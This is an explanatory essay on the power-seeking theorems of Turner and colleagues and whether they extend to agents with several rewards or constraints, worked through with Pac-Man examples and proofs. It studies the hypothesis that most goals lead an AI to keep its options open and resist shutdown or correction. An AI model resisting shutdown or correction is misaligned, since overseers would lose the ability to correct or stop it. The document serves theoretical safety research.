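# Whether power-seeking theorems cover agents with several objectives or constraints

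## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about artificial agents. Roughly, they state that in environments with enough symmetry, an agent keeps its options open under most of the goals it could have. An agent loses its options when someone switches it off, so the theorems bear on an old worry in AI safety that a capable system would resist shutdown even if no one had asked it to. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had argued informally for something of this kind. Alexander Turner and several co-authors stated the premises explicitly and proved theorems from them.

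The theory comes from two papers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) covers agents that choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument doesn't depend on perfect choice. In both papers the agent has a single reward function or utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen. Many agents have several such rules, or must also respect limits on what they do. Whether the theorems cover those agents depends on which steps of the single-reward proof still hold for them.

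### Pac-Man and six versions of one goal

Turner and Tadepalli use a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or right, where he can finish at an apple or at a cherry. Death, the apple and the cherry are the three *outcomes*, the end results the agent can bring about. If an agent's utility function assigns 10 to death, 5 to the apple and 0 to the cherry, an agent that maximises it goes left and dies, which is consistent with the theory. The theory concerns what happens across the six ways of assigning these three numbers to the outcomes.

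| Death | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome | Pac-Man goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry | Right |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Left |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry | Right |

Survival is optimal in four of the six assignments. Two outcomes lie to the right and one to the left, so the highest number lands on the right twice as often. Any three different numbers would give the same split.

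The part that generalises is a way of matching up the rows. Death is best under the goal (10, 5, 0). Swapping the utilities of death and the apple gives (5, 10, 0), and swapping those of death and the cherry gives (0, 5, 10). Pac-Man survives under both. The same swaps turn (10, 0, 5), the only other goal that favours death, into (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). Each goal that favours dying is therefore matched with two that favour living, and all four of those are different.

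### Lotteries, orbits and copies

In a bigger environment, an agent can rarely choose an outcome directly. It follows a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. If chance plays a part, the policy produces a *lottery*, a list of probabilities, one per outcome, that add up to one. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery in which that outcome has probability one. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility.

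C is the set of all lotteries the agent can choose from. The *smaller set* A contains the lotteries in C that the agent can get without keeping its options open, and the *larger set* B contains those it can get only by keeping its options open. For Pac-Man, A is {death} and B is {apple, cherry}.

A *shuffle*, which the papers call a permutation, reassigns which outcome gets which utility. The *orbit* of a utility function is the set of distinct utility functions that shuffles of it can produce. If three outcomes have three different utilities, the orbit has six members. If the apple and the cherry had the same utility, the orbit would have only three members, because swapping the two fruits would change nothing.

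"Larger" also has an exact meaning, which depends on copies of one set inside another, not just on the number of lotteries. B contains a *copy* of A if swapping outcome labels turns A into part of B. Repeating the swap must undo it, as it does when death and the apple are exchanged. B contains n copies of A if there are n such swaps, each taking A to its own part of B and leaving the other swaps' parts unchanged. So {apple, cherry} contains two copies of {death}.

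An agent has an *n-to-1 tendency* toward B when, in every orbit, at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A. A version favours B if it makes the agent more likely to choose something from B than something from A, and ties count for neither side. This is a strong property because it must hold in every orbit, whatever utility function one starts from, including one written to reward dying. Turner and Tadepalli also derive the weaker result that, for at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit, the agent is at least as likely to choose from B as from A. For Pac-Man, that bound is two thirds.

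Tendencies of this kind are not transitive. A commenter on Turner's Alignment Forum post about the 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (the post has the same title) gave a small counterexample. Suppose that under three versions of a goal, option A scores 1, 2, 3, option B scores 3, 1, 2, and option C scores 2, 3, 1. A beats B under two of the three versions, B beats C under two, and C beats A under two. Proofs that most versions favour A over B and that most favour B over C therefore do not establish that most favour A over C. The same commenter later noted that this problem does not arise for yes-or-no properties, such as whether a set contains an optimal choice.

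### The counting proof

An agent's *targeting parameter* is the input one varies to redirect it. For Pac-Man this is the utility function, but it can be anything a shuffle can act on. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a toy agent whose parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. It picks death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. An agent is *retargetable* from A to B if, whenever a parameter makes it favour A, a shuffled version of that parameter makes it favour B.

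To quantify this, Turner and Tadepalli require n shuffles. Each must turn every A-favouring parameter in the orbit into a B-favouring one. The results must be parameters the agent could have, which is a real restriction if some utility functions are excluded. Two different shuffles must never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different ones. Their main theorem (Theorem 3.6) is that an agent that meets these conditions has an n-to-1 tendency toward B.

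The proof counts how many versions in any given orbit favour A and how many favour B. If k versions favour A, applying one of the n shuffles to them gives k permissible parameters that favour B. These are all different, because a shuffle can be reversed and so cannot send two versions to the same result. Each of the other shuffles gives k more versions that favour B, and different shuffles never produce the same version. The orbit therefore contains at least nk versions that favour B, compared with k that favour A. In the Pac-Man table, k and n are both 2, which gives four goals that favour survival. These and the two that favour death make up the whole orbit.

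Turner and Tadepalli show how much the ban on collisions contributes by constructing an agent that violates it. The agent's parameter is an ordering of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The agent favours death at (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1) and survival at the other three orderings. Exchanging the first and second entries turns each death-favouring ordering into a survival-favouring one, and so does exchanging the first and third. Without collisions, two such exchanges would establish a tendency towards survival of at least two to one. Here the six results fall on only three orderings, each reached twice, so the agent favours survival at three orderings and death at three, a tendency of only one to one.

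### Optimal agents and POWER

The 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues proved its results in a narrower setting, Markov decision processes. These are the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. Each process has finitely many states, a choice of actions in each state, and fixed probabilities for which state comes next. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight later rewards get. In this setting, the lotteries are records of how much discounted time a policy spends in each state.

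They also wanted a measure of power, and took up the philosophers' idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Given one reward function R, the best total an agent can obtain from a state s shows how well it can pursue that goal from there; this is the optimal value V\*(s, γ). Averaging over many reward functions shows how well it can pursue goals in general. With two corrections, that average is what Turner and colleagues call POWER:

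POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the quantity from growing without bound as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave, has POWER 1/2, the mean of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two states has POWER 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws.

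These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. For example, a distribution that rewards only the terminal state makes that state the most powerful in the environment. Turner and colleagues therefore shuffle the distributions and count how many versions favor each action, as with the Pac-Man utilities. They consider cases where the futures open after one action contain a copy of those open after another. Under suitable conditions on how the agent can reach these futures, they prove that the first action tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal, at every discount rate. They admit that real environments seldom have symmetries exact enough for the theorem to apply.

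The more widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Temporary rewards don't affect that average, so only the agent's long-run behaviour matters. These agents tend to end up in larger sets of long-run behaviours, so they tend not to settle permanently in any one particular state if they could settle elsewhere. An agent can't leave a terminal state, so average-reward maximisers tend not to enter it. In Pac-Man, the "game over" screen is one terminal state and there are thousands of other places to finish, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying straight away, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score. The same applies to shutdown if a designer models it as a terminal state. The conclusion is weaker for ordinary states. A robot will tend not to idle for ever on a given spot in the middle of a room, but it may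 well cross that spot.

Optimal agents do not always move toward states with more POWER. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one direction leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. With the same uniform rewards, the direction with more POWER is optimal with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, because for most reward functions the more powerful state is a detour. The results that carry over to other kinds of agent concern larger and smaller sets of lotteries and do not involve POWER as a quantity.

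The 2021 theorems also left open how strong the tendency is. They showed only that at least as many versions of a reward function favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues conjectured that 500 times as many options would mean 500 times as many reward functions favouring the larger set, which Turner and Tadepalli later proved.

### Dropping optimality

Minimising utility instead of maximising it gives a first sign that optimality isn't essential. Minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative, so an agent that always picks the worst outcome also survives in four of the six Pac-Man versions. It dies only in the two where death has utility 0.

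Turner and Tadepalli's general result for such cases (Theorem A.13) has two premises. First, the probability that the agent picks something from a given set must depend only on the expected utilities of the lotteries in that set and in C. Second, B must contain n copies of A, obtained through swaps that leave C as a whole unchanged. The agent then has an n-to-1 tendency toward B over A. The underlying lemma does not require the parameter to be a single utility function, which matters when an agent has several rewards.

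Two observations do most of the work in the proof. If one relabels the lotteries and the utilities in the same way, expected utilities stay put, since each product of a probability and a utility turns up again elsewhere in the sum. And an agent is at least as likely to choose something from a set as from any part of that set. Write p(X | u) for the probability of choosing from X under utility function u, let φ be a swap that carries A to its copy A′ inside B, and suppose that u favours A. Then

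p(B | φu) ≥ p(A′ | φu) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(A′ | u) = p(A | φu).

Comparing the two ends shows that the agent favours B after the swap. Collisions are also impossible. Suppose u and w both favour A, and one swap applied to u gives the same function as another swap applied to w. The first swap leaves the second swap's copy of A in place, so the chance of A under w equals the chance of that copy under u, which is smaller than the chance of A under u. The same reasoning with u and w exchanged shows that the chance of A under w is larger than the chance of A under u, which is a contradiction.

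The proviso about C can weaken the theorem's guarantee. A third route in the Pac-Man maze might lead to death or the apple on the toss of a coin. Swapping death and the apple would leave that gamble unchanged, but swapping death and the cherry would turn it into a gamble between the cherry and the apple, which the maze does not offer. The second swap would therefore no longer qualify, and the theorem would guarantee only a one-to-one tendency instead of two-to-one. The actual tendency may still be two-to-one, as it is for a maximiser, but this needs a separate proof.

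Turner and Tadepalli list the main rules that the theorem covers. The table shows what each rule does across the six Pac-Man versions. They work out four of the rows, and the rows for best-of-k and quantilising follow from the definitions of those rules.

| Rule | How the agent chooses | Favours survival | Favours death | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Highest expected utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
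| Minimising | Lowest expected utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice, temperature 1 | At random, with exponentially more weight on higher expected utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Best-of-k, k = 2 | Draws k lotteries at random, takes the best | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | At random among lotteries that reach the threshold | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Quantilising, top half, uniform base | At random from the top fraction of lotteries | 4 | 2 | 0 |

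The two-to-one tendency towards survival also holds for a satisficing agent, which settles for any outcome that is good enough, but it is much weaker than for a maximiser. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, two outcomes always pass. If death has utility 0, the agent is certain to survive. Otherwise death and one fruit pass, and the agent picks each with probability one half. Survival is therefore more likely than death in a third of the orbit and equally likely in the rest. (The caption to Turner and Tadepalli's table gives the first figure as two thirds, which does not match the entries.) The tendency holds because no case in the orbit favours death. A maximiser favours survival in four cases and death in two, yet the term "n-to-1 tendency" covers both results.

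A quantilising agent, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to a maximising one, draws from the best fraction of some base distribution over lotteries. The proof for these agents assumes that the base distribution is uniform. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result extends to any base distribution that gives each lottery in B at least as much probability as any lottery in A. The result may fail if the base distribution favours A, because the agent's choices can then favour A too.

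An agent that ignores its utility function and picks an outcome at random favours survival in all six versions, because there are two fruits and one ghost. Picking random moves is different, and Turner and Tadepalli compare it to turning a steering wheel at random rather than driving to a random destination.

### Agents that do not retarget

The theorems do not apply to some agents. The papers' example is an agent that always chooses the same option, say death, whatever its utility function. All six versions favour A, and no shuffle changes that. The premise about expected utilities fails because this agent's choice does not depend on what the options are worth. Lack of skill can have a similar effect. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple room by room. Turner and Tadepalli infer from published scores that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm,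 never gets out of the first room. Rearranging the rewards for items elsewhere makes no difference to what such a learner does.

In the same game, the tendency depends on what one shuffles. The player has five opening moves. If rewards attach to the moves themselves, an agent that greedily takes the best-rewarded move has a four-to-one tendency to do something other than climb down the ladder. Now suppose that every move except climbing down is fatal, and attach rewards to where the player ends up. Most versions then favour staying alive, and therefore climbing down, so the tendency reverses even though the environment is the same. For an agent that maximises the reward of the screen it sees after 1,000 steps, n is the number of possible screens that require leaving the first room divided by the number that do not, rounded down. This n is large because leaving opens up many more combinations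 of rooms, items and points.

### "Most" is a count

All of these results count shuffles, so four out of six is not the probability that a newly built Pac-Man agent will survive. If a designer chooses the goal (10, 5, 0) nine times out of ten, the agent dies at least nine times out of ten, even though it survives under four of the six shuffles. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that their "most" weights every shuffle equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. They add that designers usually try to write good reward functions, but that finding the shuffles that don't encourage bad power-seeking may still be hard.

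The count becomes a probability in one case, when every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, though nobody writes reward functions this way. Shuffling the rewards then leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has a single member. A tendency that holds in every orbit must therefore hold for that distribution itself, which makes the larger set at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an optimal choice.

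In the abstract of his dissertation, Turner (2022) goes further, writing that his theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction", since most agent goals conflict with ours. Moving from "most" to "very probably" requires a premise about how agents acquire their goals, which no theorem in either paper supplies. Critics of the counting approach dispute that premise. Both papers, however, state that they do not prove that real AI systems will seek power.

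## What the proof needs when an agent has several rewards

For most ways of combining several rewards, no single reward ranks the agent's policies the same way. The theorems therefore can't always be extended by replacing the rewards with one equivalent reward. The proof has to handle the whole list of rewards directly, which requires very little change.

### Why several rewards rarely reduce to one

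*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies Markov decision processes with k reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ. Jᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total of reward i when the agent follows policy π. The paper defines an objective as any rule that uses J₁, …, Jₖ to rank all the policies, and it defines four examples. In the table, π₁ and π₂ are any two policies, and c (or cᵢ, for reward i) is a fixed threshold.

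| Objective | π₂ ranks above π₁ if | One reward can reproduce the ranking if |
|---|---|---|
| LexMax | π₂ has the higher J on the first reward on which they differ | Only one reward matters, because each of the others is constant, ranks policies the same way or ranks them in exact reverse |
| MaxMin | π₂'s lowest J is higher than π₁'s lowest J | One reward's J is never higher than any other's |
| MaxSat | π₂ satisfies Jᵢ ≥ cᵢ for more of the rewards | No threshold separates any two policies |
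| ConSat | J₁(π₁) is below c and J₁(π₂) is higher than J₁(π₁); or both policies reach c on J₁ and π₂ has the higher J₂ | J₁ never exceeds c, J₁ never falls below c, or both rewards rank policies alike |

(The printed definition of MaxSat has the comparison backwards, as the proof that uses it makes clear. The exception for MaxMin also leaves out a case: if all the rewards rank policies alike, so does their minimum, and any one of them will do.)

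The exceptions follow from a general theorem about Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. If a single Markovian reward ranks every policy as the objective does, in the same environment and with the same discount rate, then so does some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ with fixed weights. An objective whose ranking differs from that of every weighted sum therefore has no equivalent single reward of this kind.

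The proof uses the fact that each Jᵢ is linear in the discounted time a policy spends on each state and action. If two policies have the same k totals, the objective ranks them equal, so the single reward must also give them equal totals. A linear quantity that stays the same whenever k other linear quantities do is a weighted sum of those k. Most of the technical work is showing that the policies of one environment cover enough cases for this step. Skalse and Abate compare the result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members'.

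The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. Reproducing only the best one is much easier, because if a policy always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 0 for its actions and −1 for all others makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

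Reducing several rewards to one can fail to preserve even the best policy. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget. If foraging all the time would use up twice the budget, the animal's best policy is to choose at random, foraging half the time. Under a single reward, the value of that policy is the average of the values of foraging and not foraging, so it can't be better than both.

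A reward that only reproduces the best policy isn't much use for the power-seeking theorems. One can write it down only after working out what the agent will choose, so it doesn't help predict how that choice changes when someone shuffles the original rewards.

Some agents with several rewards reduce to the single-reward case. For example, an agent with two rewards might score each outcome by the lower of the two and maximise the expected score. That score is an ordinary utility function, so the published theorem applies unchanged. MaxMin instead averages each reward first and then takes the lowest average. This can give a different result. If a coin toss decides between an outcome worth 10 and 0 on the two rewards and one worth 0 and 10, the toss is worth 5 under MaxMin but 0 if outcomes are scored first, because one reward always ends up at 0.

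### Replacing the utility function with a list

Turner and Tadepalli derive their theorem for agents with one utility function from Lemma B.9, a more general result in their appendix. The lemma's targeting parameter θ can be anything that shuffles act on. They don't apply the lemma to lists of rewards, so the extension below is a derivation from it, not a published theorem.

The lemma concerns a quantity f(X | θ), such as the probability that the agent chooses from a set X when its parameter is θ. It has four premises:

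1. Shuffling a permitted parameter always gives another permitted parameter.
2. B contains n copies of A. (The lemma also allows each copy to sit inside a bigger part of B, if the other swaps leave that part unchanged.)
3. Applying one of the n swaps to both X and θ never lowers f.
4. Adding lotteries to X never lowers f.

If the premises hold, the agent has an n-to-1 tendency toward B. The third premise requires each swap to leave f exactly unchanged, although it appears to let f rise. Repeating a swap undoes it, so if f rose the first time, it would fall the second time, which the premise forbids.

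Suppose the agent has k reward functions u₁, …, uₖ over the same outcomes. They form a grid with a row for each outcome and a column for each reward. A *joint shuffle* reorders whole rows, so all the rewards for one outcome move together to another. The *value vector* of a lottery x, (x·u₁, …, x·uₖ), lists its expected value under each reward.

Let θ be the whole grid and let every grid of real numbers be permitted. The first premise then holds, because shuffling the rows of a grid gives another grid. For the third, apply a swap φ to a lottery and to all the rewards. As with a single utility function, this leaves each expected value where it was (φx·φuᵢ = x·uᵢ for every i), so the value vector doesn't change. Suppose that the agent's probability p of choosing from X depends only on the value vectors of the lotteries in X and in C, the set of everything it can choose. Relabelling X, C and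 θ together then leaves p as it was. If the swap also maps C onto itself, then

p(φX | φθ) = p(X | θ),

which is the third premise. The fourth holds because p is a probability. The only premise left is the one about copies, which gives this result:

*Suppose an agent's choice probabilities depend only on value vectors, and B contains n copies of A through swaps that leave C unchanged. Then in every orbit under joint shuffles, at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A.*

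The result holds even if the agent treats its rewards unequally, for example by ranking one above all the others or by putting a threshold on one and not on another, because the swaps exchange outcomes, not rewards. It even covers an agent that always picks the lottery with the worst value vector, by whatever standard. All four of Skalse and Abate's objectives qualify if the agent picks a top-ranked option and breaks ties evenly at random.

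The derivation assumes that all k values come from the same lottery. If lotteries record discounted time in each state, the rewards must share a discount rate, as Skalse and Abate also assume. With different rates, each policy produces a different record for each rate, and a swap has to match up all the records at once. If lotteries are ordinary probabilities over outcomes, the argument also works for an agent that considers the probability of each combination of rewards rather than just expected values, including one that dislikes risk, because relabelling the outcomes and rewards together doesn't change those probabilities.

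### A running example

Suppose Pac-Man has two rewards, and the three outcomes are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The first two vectors each do well on only one reward, and (4, 4) is a modest compromise. A joint shuffle can assign the vectors to the outcomes in six ways.

| Version | Death | Apple | Cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
| 2 | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 10) |
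| 3 | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | (4, 4) |
| 4 | (0, 10) | (4, 4) | (10, 0) |
| 5 | (4, 4) | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| 6 | (4, 4) | (0, 10) | (10, 0) |

Each vector belongs to death in two versions and to a fruit in four, so any agent with a single favourite among the three vectors dies in two versions and survives in four. For example, a MaxMin agent chooses (4, 4) and dies in versions 5 and 6. Swapping the vectors of death and the apple turns those into versions 2 and 4, and swapping the vectors of death and the cherry turns them into versions 3 and 1. These swaps match each version in which the agent dies with two in which it survives, as they do for a single utility function, but with vectors in place of numbers.

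### Shuffling each reward separately

A joint shuffle preserves the conflict between the rewards, because the agent always faces the same three vectors and only which outcome gets which vector changes. The rewards might instead be shuffled separately, for instance if different people specified them independently. In the running example, the first reward's numbers (10, 0 and 4) can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways, and so can the second's, which makes 36 versions.

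The tendency still holds when each reward is shuffled separately. Separate shuffles include the joint ones, because the same shuffle can be applied to every reward. The larger orbit is therefore a union of joint orbits that don't overlap. In each joint orbit, at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A, so the same is true of the larger orbit.

The 36 versions fall into six joint orbits of six each. In one orbit the vectors are (10, 10), (0, 0) and (4, 4), so the two rewards don't conflict. In another the vectors are (10, 4), (0, 0) and (4, 10), and a MaxMin agent is indifferent between the first and third. A MaxMin agent that breaks ties evenly favours survival in 22 of the 36 versions, death in 10 and neither in 4, so it favours survival slightly more than twice as often as death.

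A two-to-one count over all 36 versions doesn't imply the result for joint shuffles, because the 36 could include a joint orbit in which most versions favour death. The result for joint shuffles is therefore stronger, and it answers the more specific question of what happens when the trade-offs stay the same.

### When the derivation breaks

An agent that always picks death, whatever its rewards, is the simplest case of a choice that depends on an outcome's label. Even a tie-breaking rule that depends on the label can reverse the tendency to survive. Suppose an agent maximises the sum of its two rewards. In the running example the sums are 10, 10 and 8, so (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie. If the agent breaks ties in favour of death, it dies in versions 1 to 4 and survives only in 5 and 6. This two-to-one tendency towards death comes entirely from the tie-breaking. The third premise fails because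 the agent still breaks ties in favour of death after death is swapped with the apple.

A bias towards B preserves the tendency toward B. If the same agent breaks ties in favour of survival, it survives in all six versions. The general argument uses Turner and Tadepalli's Lemma B.1. Let p be a rule with an n-to-1 tendency toward B, and let q be a biased rule that is always at least as likely as p to choose from B and never more likely than p to choose from A. Then q favours B in every version where p does, and favours A only in versions where p does, so the n-to-1 tendency carries over to q even though q depends on labels.

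#### Fixed objectives and plausible parameters

Designers may hold one objective fixed while the others vary. Suppose an agent maximises the sum of two rewards. The first gives 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in any order, and the second always gives 11 to death and 0 to the fruits. Death is then optimal in all six versions. A joint shuffle would move the 11 to a fruit, but no one intends to build that agent, so the shuffled grid isn't among the parameters being considered.

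One can also treat the fixed reward as part of the agent's decision rule instead of its parameter. The parameters are then closed under shuffling, but the derivation still fails because the rule depends on the label "death".

The proof can still use any swap that leaves the fixed objective unchanged. If the fixed reward gives 3 to the cherry and 0 to both death and the apple, death can be swapped with the apple but no longer with the cherry, so the guarantee falls from two-to-one to one-to-one. The actual tendency may be stronger than this guarantee, since this fixed reward favours a fruit.

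The same condition applies when designers would never choose certain rewards. Turner and Tadepalli's general lemma on retargeting, B.7, requires only that, whenever a plausible parameter favours A, all n of the shuffles in the proof turn it into another plausible parameter. The set of plausible parameters doesn't have to be closed under every shuffle. The count then includes only the plausible members of each orbit. Suppose no designer would give the apple the compromise vector (4, 4), which rules out versions 2 and 4. A MaxMin agent dies in versions 5 and 6 and survives in 1 and 3, so only a one-to-one tendency remains.

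Considering more parameters plausible can therefore make the condition easier or harder to meet. A new parameter that favours B may be the missing partner of one that favours A, but one that favours A needs n partners of its own. The condition is harder to meet with several rewards because each partner has to be plausible as a complete grid. Each reward in the grid might be ordinary on its own even though no designer would want the combination.

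#### Missing copies

If B contains no copy of A, the lemma gives no guarantee in either direction. Suppose that going right in the maze leads to the apple or the cherry on the toss of a fair coin, instead of letting Pac-Man choose. No relabelling turns certain death into a coin toss, so B contains no copy of A. The value vector of the toss is the average of the two fruits' vectors. It is (2, 7), (7, 2) or (5, 5), depending on whether death's vector is (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4).

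A MaxMin agent judges a policy by its worst value. The worst values are 0, 0 and 4 for death and 2, 2 and 5 for the toss, so the agent survives in all six versions. Skalse and Abate also define MaxMax, under which an agent judges a policy by its *best* value. The best values are 10, 10 and 4 for death and 7, 7 and 5 for the toss, so this agent dies in four of the six versions. Both agents look only at value vectors and face the same choice with the same rewards, so without copies, whether an agent tends to survive or die depends on its rule for comparing those vectors.

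#### Ties everywhere

The theorem can also be true but uninformative. If no version favours either set, the agent still counts as having an n-to-1 tendency, since zero is at least n times zero. Turner and Tadepalli mention in a footnote that, under their literal definition, any set contains any number of copies of itself, because the definition allows a "swap" that leaves every label unchanged. The lemma then gives an n-to-1 tendency from A to A for every n, which is true only because no version favours A over itself.

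This matters for rules that sort options into acceptable and unacceptable but don't choose among the acceptable ones. If A and B both contain an acceptable option in every version, neither set has an advantage. In the running example, all three vectors pass a test that rejects only dominated options, so A and B tie in all six versions under that test.

### Counting versions and measuring probabilities

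The count also leaves out how much more likely one set is than the other. For example, an agent might survive with probability 51% in four of the six versions and die for certain in the other two. The count would then show a two-to-one tendency towards survival, even though the agent's chance of dying, averaged over the six versions, is 66%.

The commenter on Turner's post who pointed out that these tendencies aren't transitive also proposed a condition that accounts for such margins, called scalar-retargetability. It requires that the same shuffle turn every parameter that makes A more likely than B by some margin c into one that makes B more likely than A by at least c. B's total probability over an orbit is then at least as large as A's.

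Agents that depend only on value vectors meet this condition automatically when B contains a copy of A. This is again a derivation. Let φ be the swap that carries A into B. By the same steps as in the original proof, B is at least as likely after the swap as A was before it, and A is at most as likely as B was. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives

p(B | φθ) − p(A | φθ) ≥ p(A | θ) − p(B | θ).

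So no agent of this kind can behave like the one with the 51% chance of survival. That agent must be responding to labels.

If the n copies of A in B don't overlap, B's average probability over an orbit is also at least n times A's. Each copy receives the same total probability over the orbit as A does, because the swap that links them only rearranges the orbit.

In the running example, death, the apple and the cherry are interchangeable, so an agent that looks only at value vectors and always picks one of the three dies with an average probability of exactly one third, whether it maximises, minimises or chooses at random. The counts vary between rules because they depend on how each rule spreads the probability across the versions. The average depends only on the maze having two fruits and one ghost.

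### What happens to POWER

POWER doesn't carry over in the same way. Turner and colleagues define it by averaging the best total an agent can obtain under each single reward function, and an agent with several rewards may have no best total to average. For MaxMin, one could use the highest achievable minimum instead. But LexMax ranks policies without giving them a score, and a rule that only rejects dominated options doesn't produce a complete ranking.

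Calculating POWER separately for each reward doesn't solve the problem. Each calculation measures what the agent could achieve if it pursued one reward and ignored the rest, so the results don't account for conflicts between rewards. If all k rewards come from the same distribution, the k results are also identical.

One can still use the original single-reward POWER to describe the environment. The theorem that keeping options open tends to lead to states with more POWER doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. But combining it with the derivation above doesn't by itself show that most agents with several rewards seek POWER, because "most" has a different meaning in each result. In the POWER theorem it means most shuffled versions of a distribution over single reward functions, while in the derivation it means most shuffled versions of one agent's list of rewards. A claim that an agent with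 several rewards seeks POWER must therefore specify which distribution defines POWER, which isn't necessary for the claim that the agent tends to choose from the larger set.

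## Agents that add up weighted rewards

The simplest way to combine several rewards is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. Whether an agent that does this tends to keep its options open depends on whether the rewards or the weights vary. If the weights stay fixed and the rewards are shuffled among outcomes, the agent has a single utility function and the published theorem applies in full. If the rewards stay with their outcomes and only the weights change, the theorem needs a different symmetry, and the tendency can be much weaker or disappear.

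### Fixed weights and shuffled rewards

With fixed weights w₁, …, wₖ, the agent's rewards add up to one utility function, u = w₁u₁ + … + wₖuₖ. A lottery's expected utility under u is the weighted sum of its expected values under the separate rewards, and the same holds for rewards that arrive over time. As *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, an agent with known weights faces an ordinary single-reward problem, which standard methods can solve. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that no other way of ranking all policies reduces to a single Markovian reward.

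Shuffling all the rewards jointly shuffles their weighted sum u in the same way. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem for choices based on expected utility therefore gives an n-to-1 tendency under its usual conditions, even for agents that don't maximise u. The weights can be negative, so the theorem also covers an agent that subtracts a penalty, provided that the same shuffle applies to the penalty.

In the running example, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, (10, 0) scores 6, while (0, 10) and (4, 4) each score 4. An agent that maximises this score picks whichever outcome has (10, 0), so it dies in versions 1 and 2 and survives in the other four, twice as many.

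Two of the scores are equal here, so the six versions of the grid give only three versions of u, each from two grids. This doesn't affect the ratio, because every version of u comes from the same number of grids. That holds in general, since a shuffle that turns one version of u into another also pairs each grid that produces the first with one that produces the second.

The result holds for each choice of weights separately, so it holds just as strongly when the weights are unknown. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the winning vector is (0, 10), and the agent dies in versions 3 and 4 instead. With equal weights, an agent that breaks ties evenly favours survival in two versions and favours neither survival nor death in the other four.

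### Fixed rewards and varying weights

Designers often decide what to measure before they tune the weights. In other cases the weights change by themselves. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of a mining company that knows how many kilos of each mineral every plan would yield. The price of each mineral changes daily. The yields are the rewards and the prices are the weights.

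The targeting parameter is now the list of weights, and a shuffle reorders them. To apply the theorem, one describes each option by its value vector instead of its probabilities over outcomes. This substitution is valid because Turner and Tadepalli's results hold for any vectors of real numbers, as they mention in a footnote. B must still contain n copies of A, but each copy now comes from exchanging rewards instead of outcomes. The exchanges must also leave the full set of value vectors unchanged.

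This symmetry is much harder to satisfy. If dying yields 10 units of the first reward and none of the second, some way of surviving must yield none of the first and 10 of the second. A maze with thousands of places to finish may have no such pair.

### Rewards built from features

Turner applied this idea in 2022 to rewards built from features, which are observed properties of a situation, such as the number of dots Pac-Man has eaten. Most real reward functions are built this way. Shuffling such a function's values among all possible states would usually give a jumble of numbers no designer would write down, but changing the weights on its features gives another reward that someone might plausibly use.

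His first example is a grid of six squares. From the start, an agent can go left to a blank square and then a triangle, or right to a blank square that leads to a circle and a star. It can stay on any square, and it maximises its average reward. If every square can have its own reward, the agent can settle on any of two squares on the left or three on the right. The three squares on the right contain only one non-overlapping copy of the two on the left, so the theorem guarantees only that going right is optimal in at least half of each orbit.

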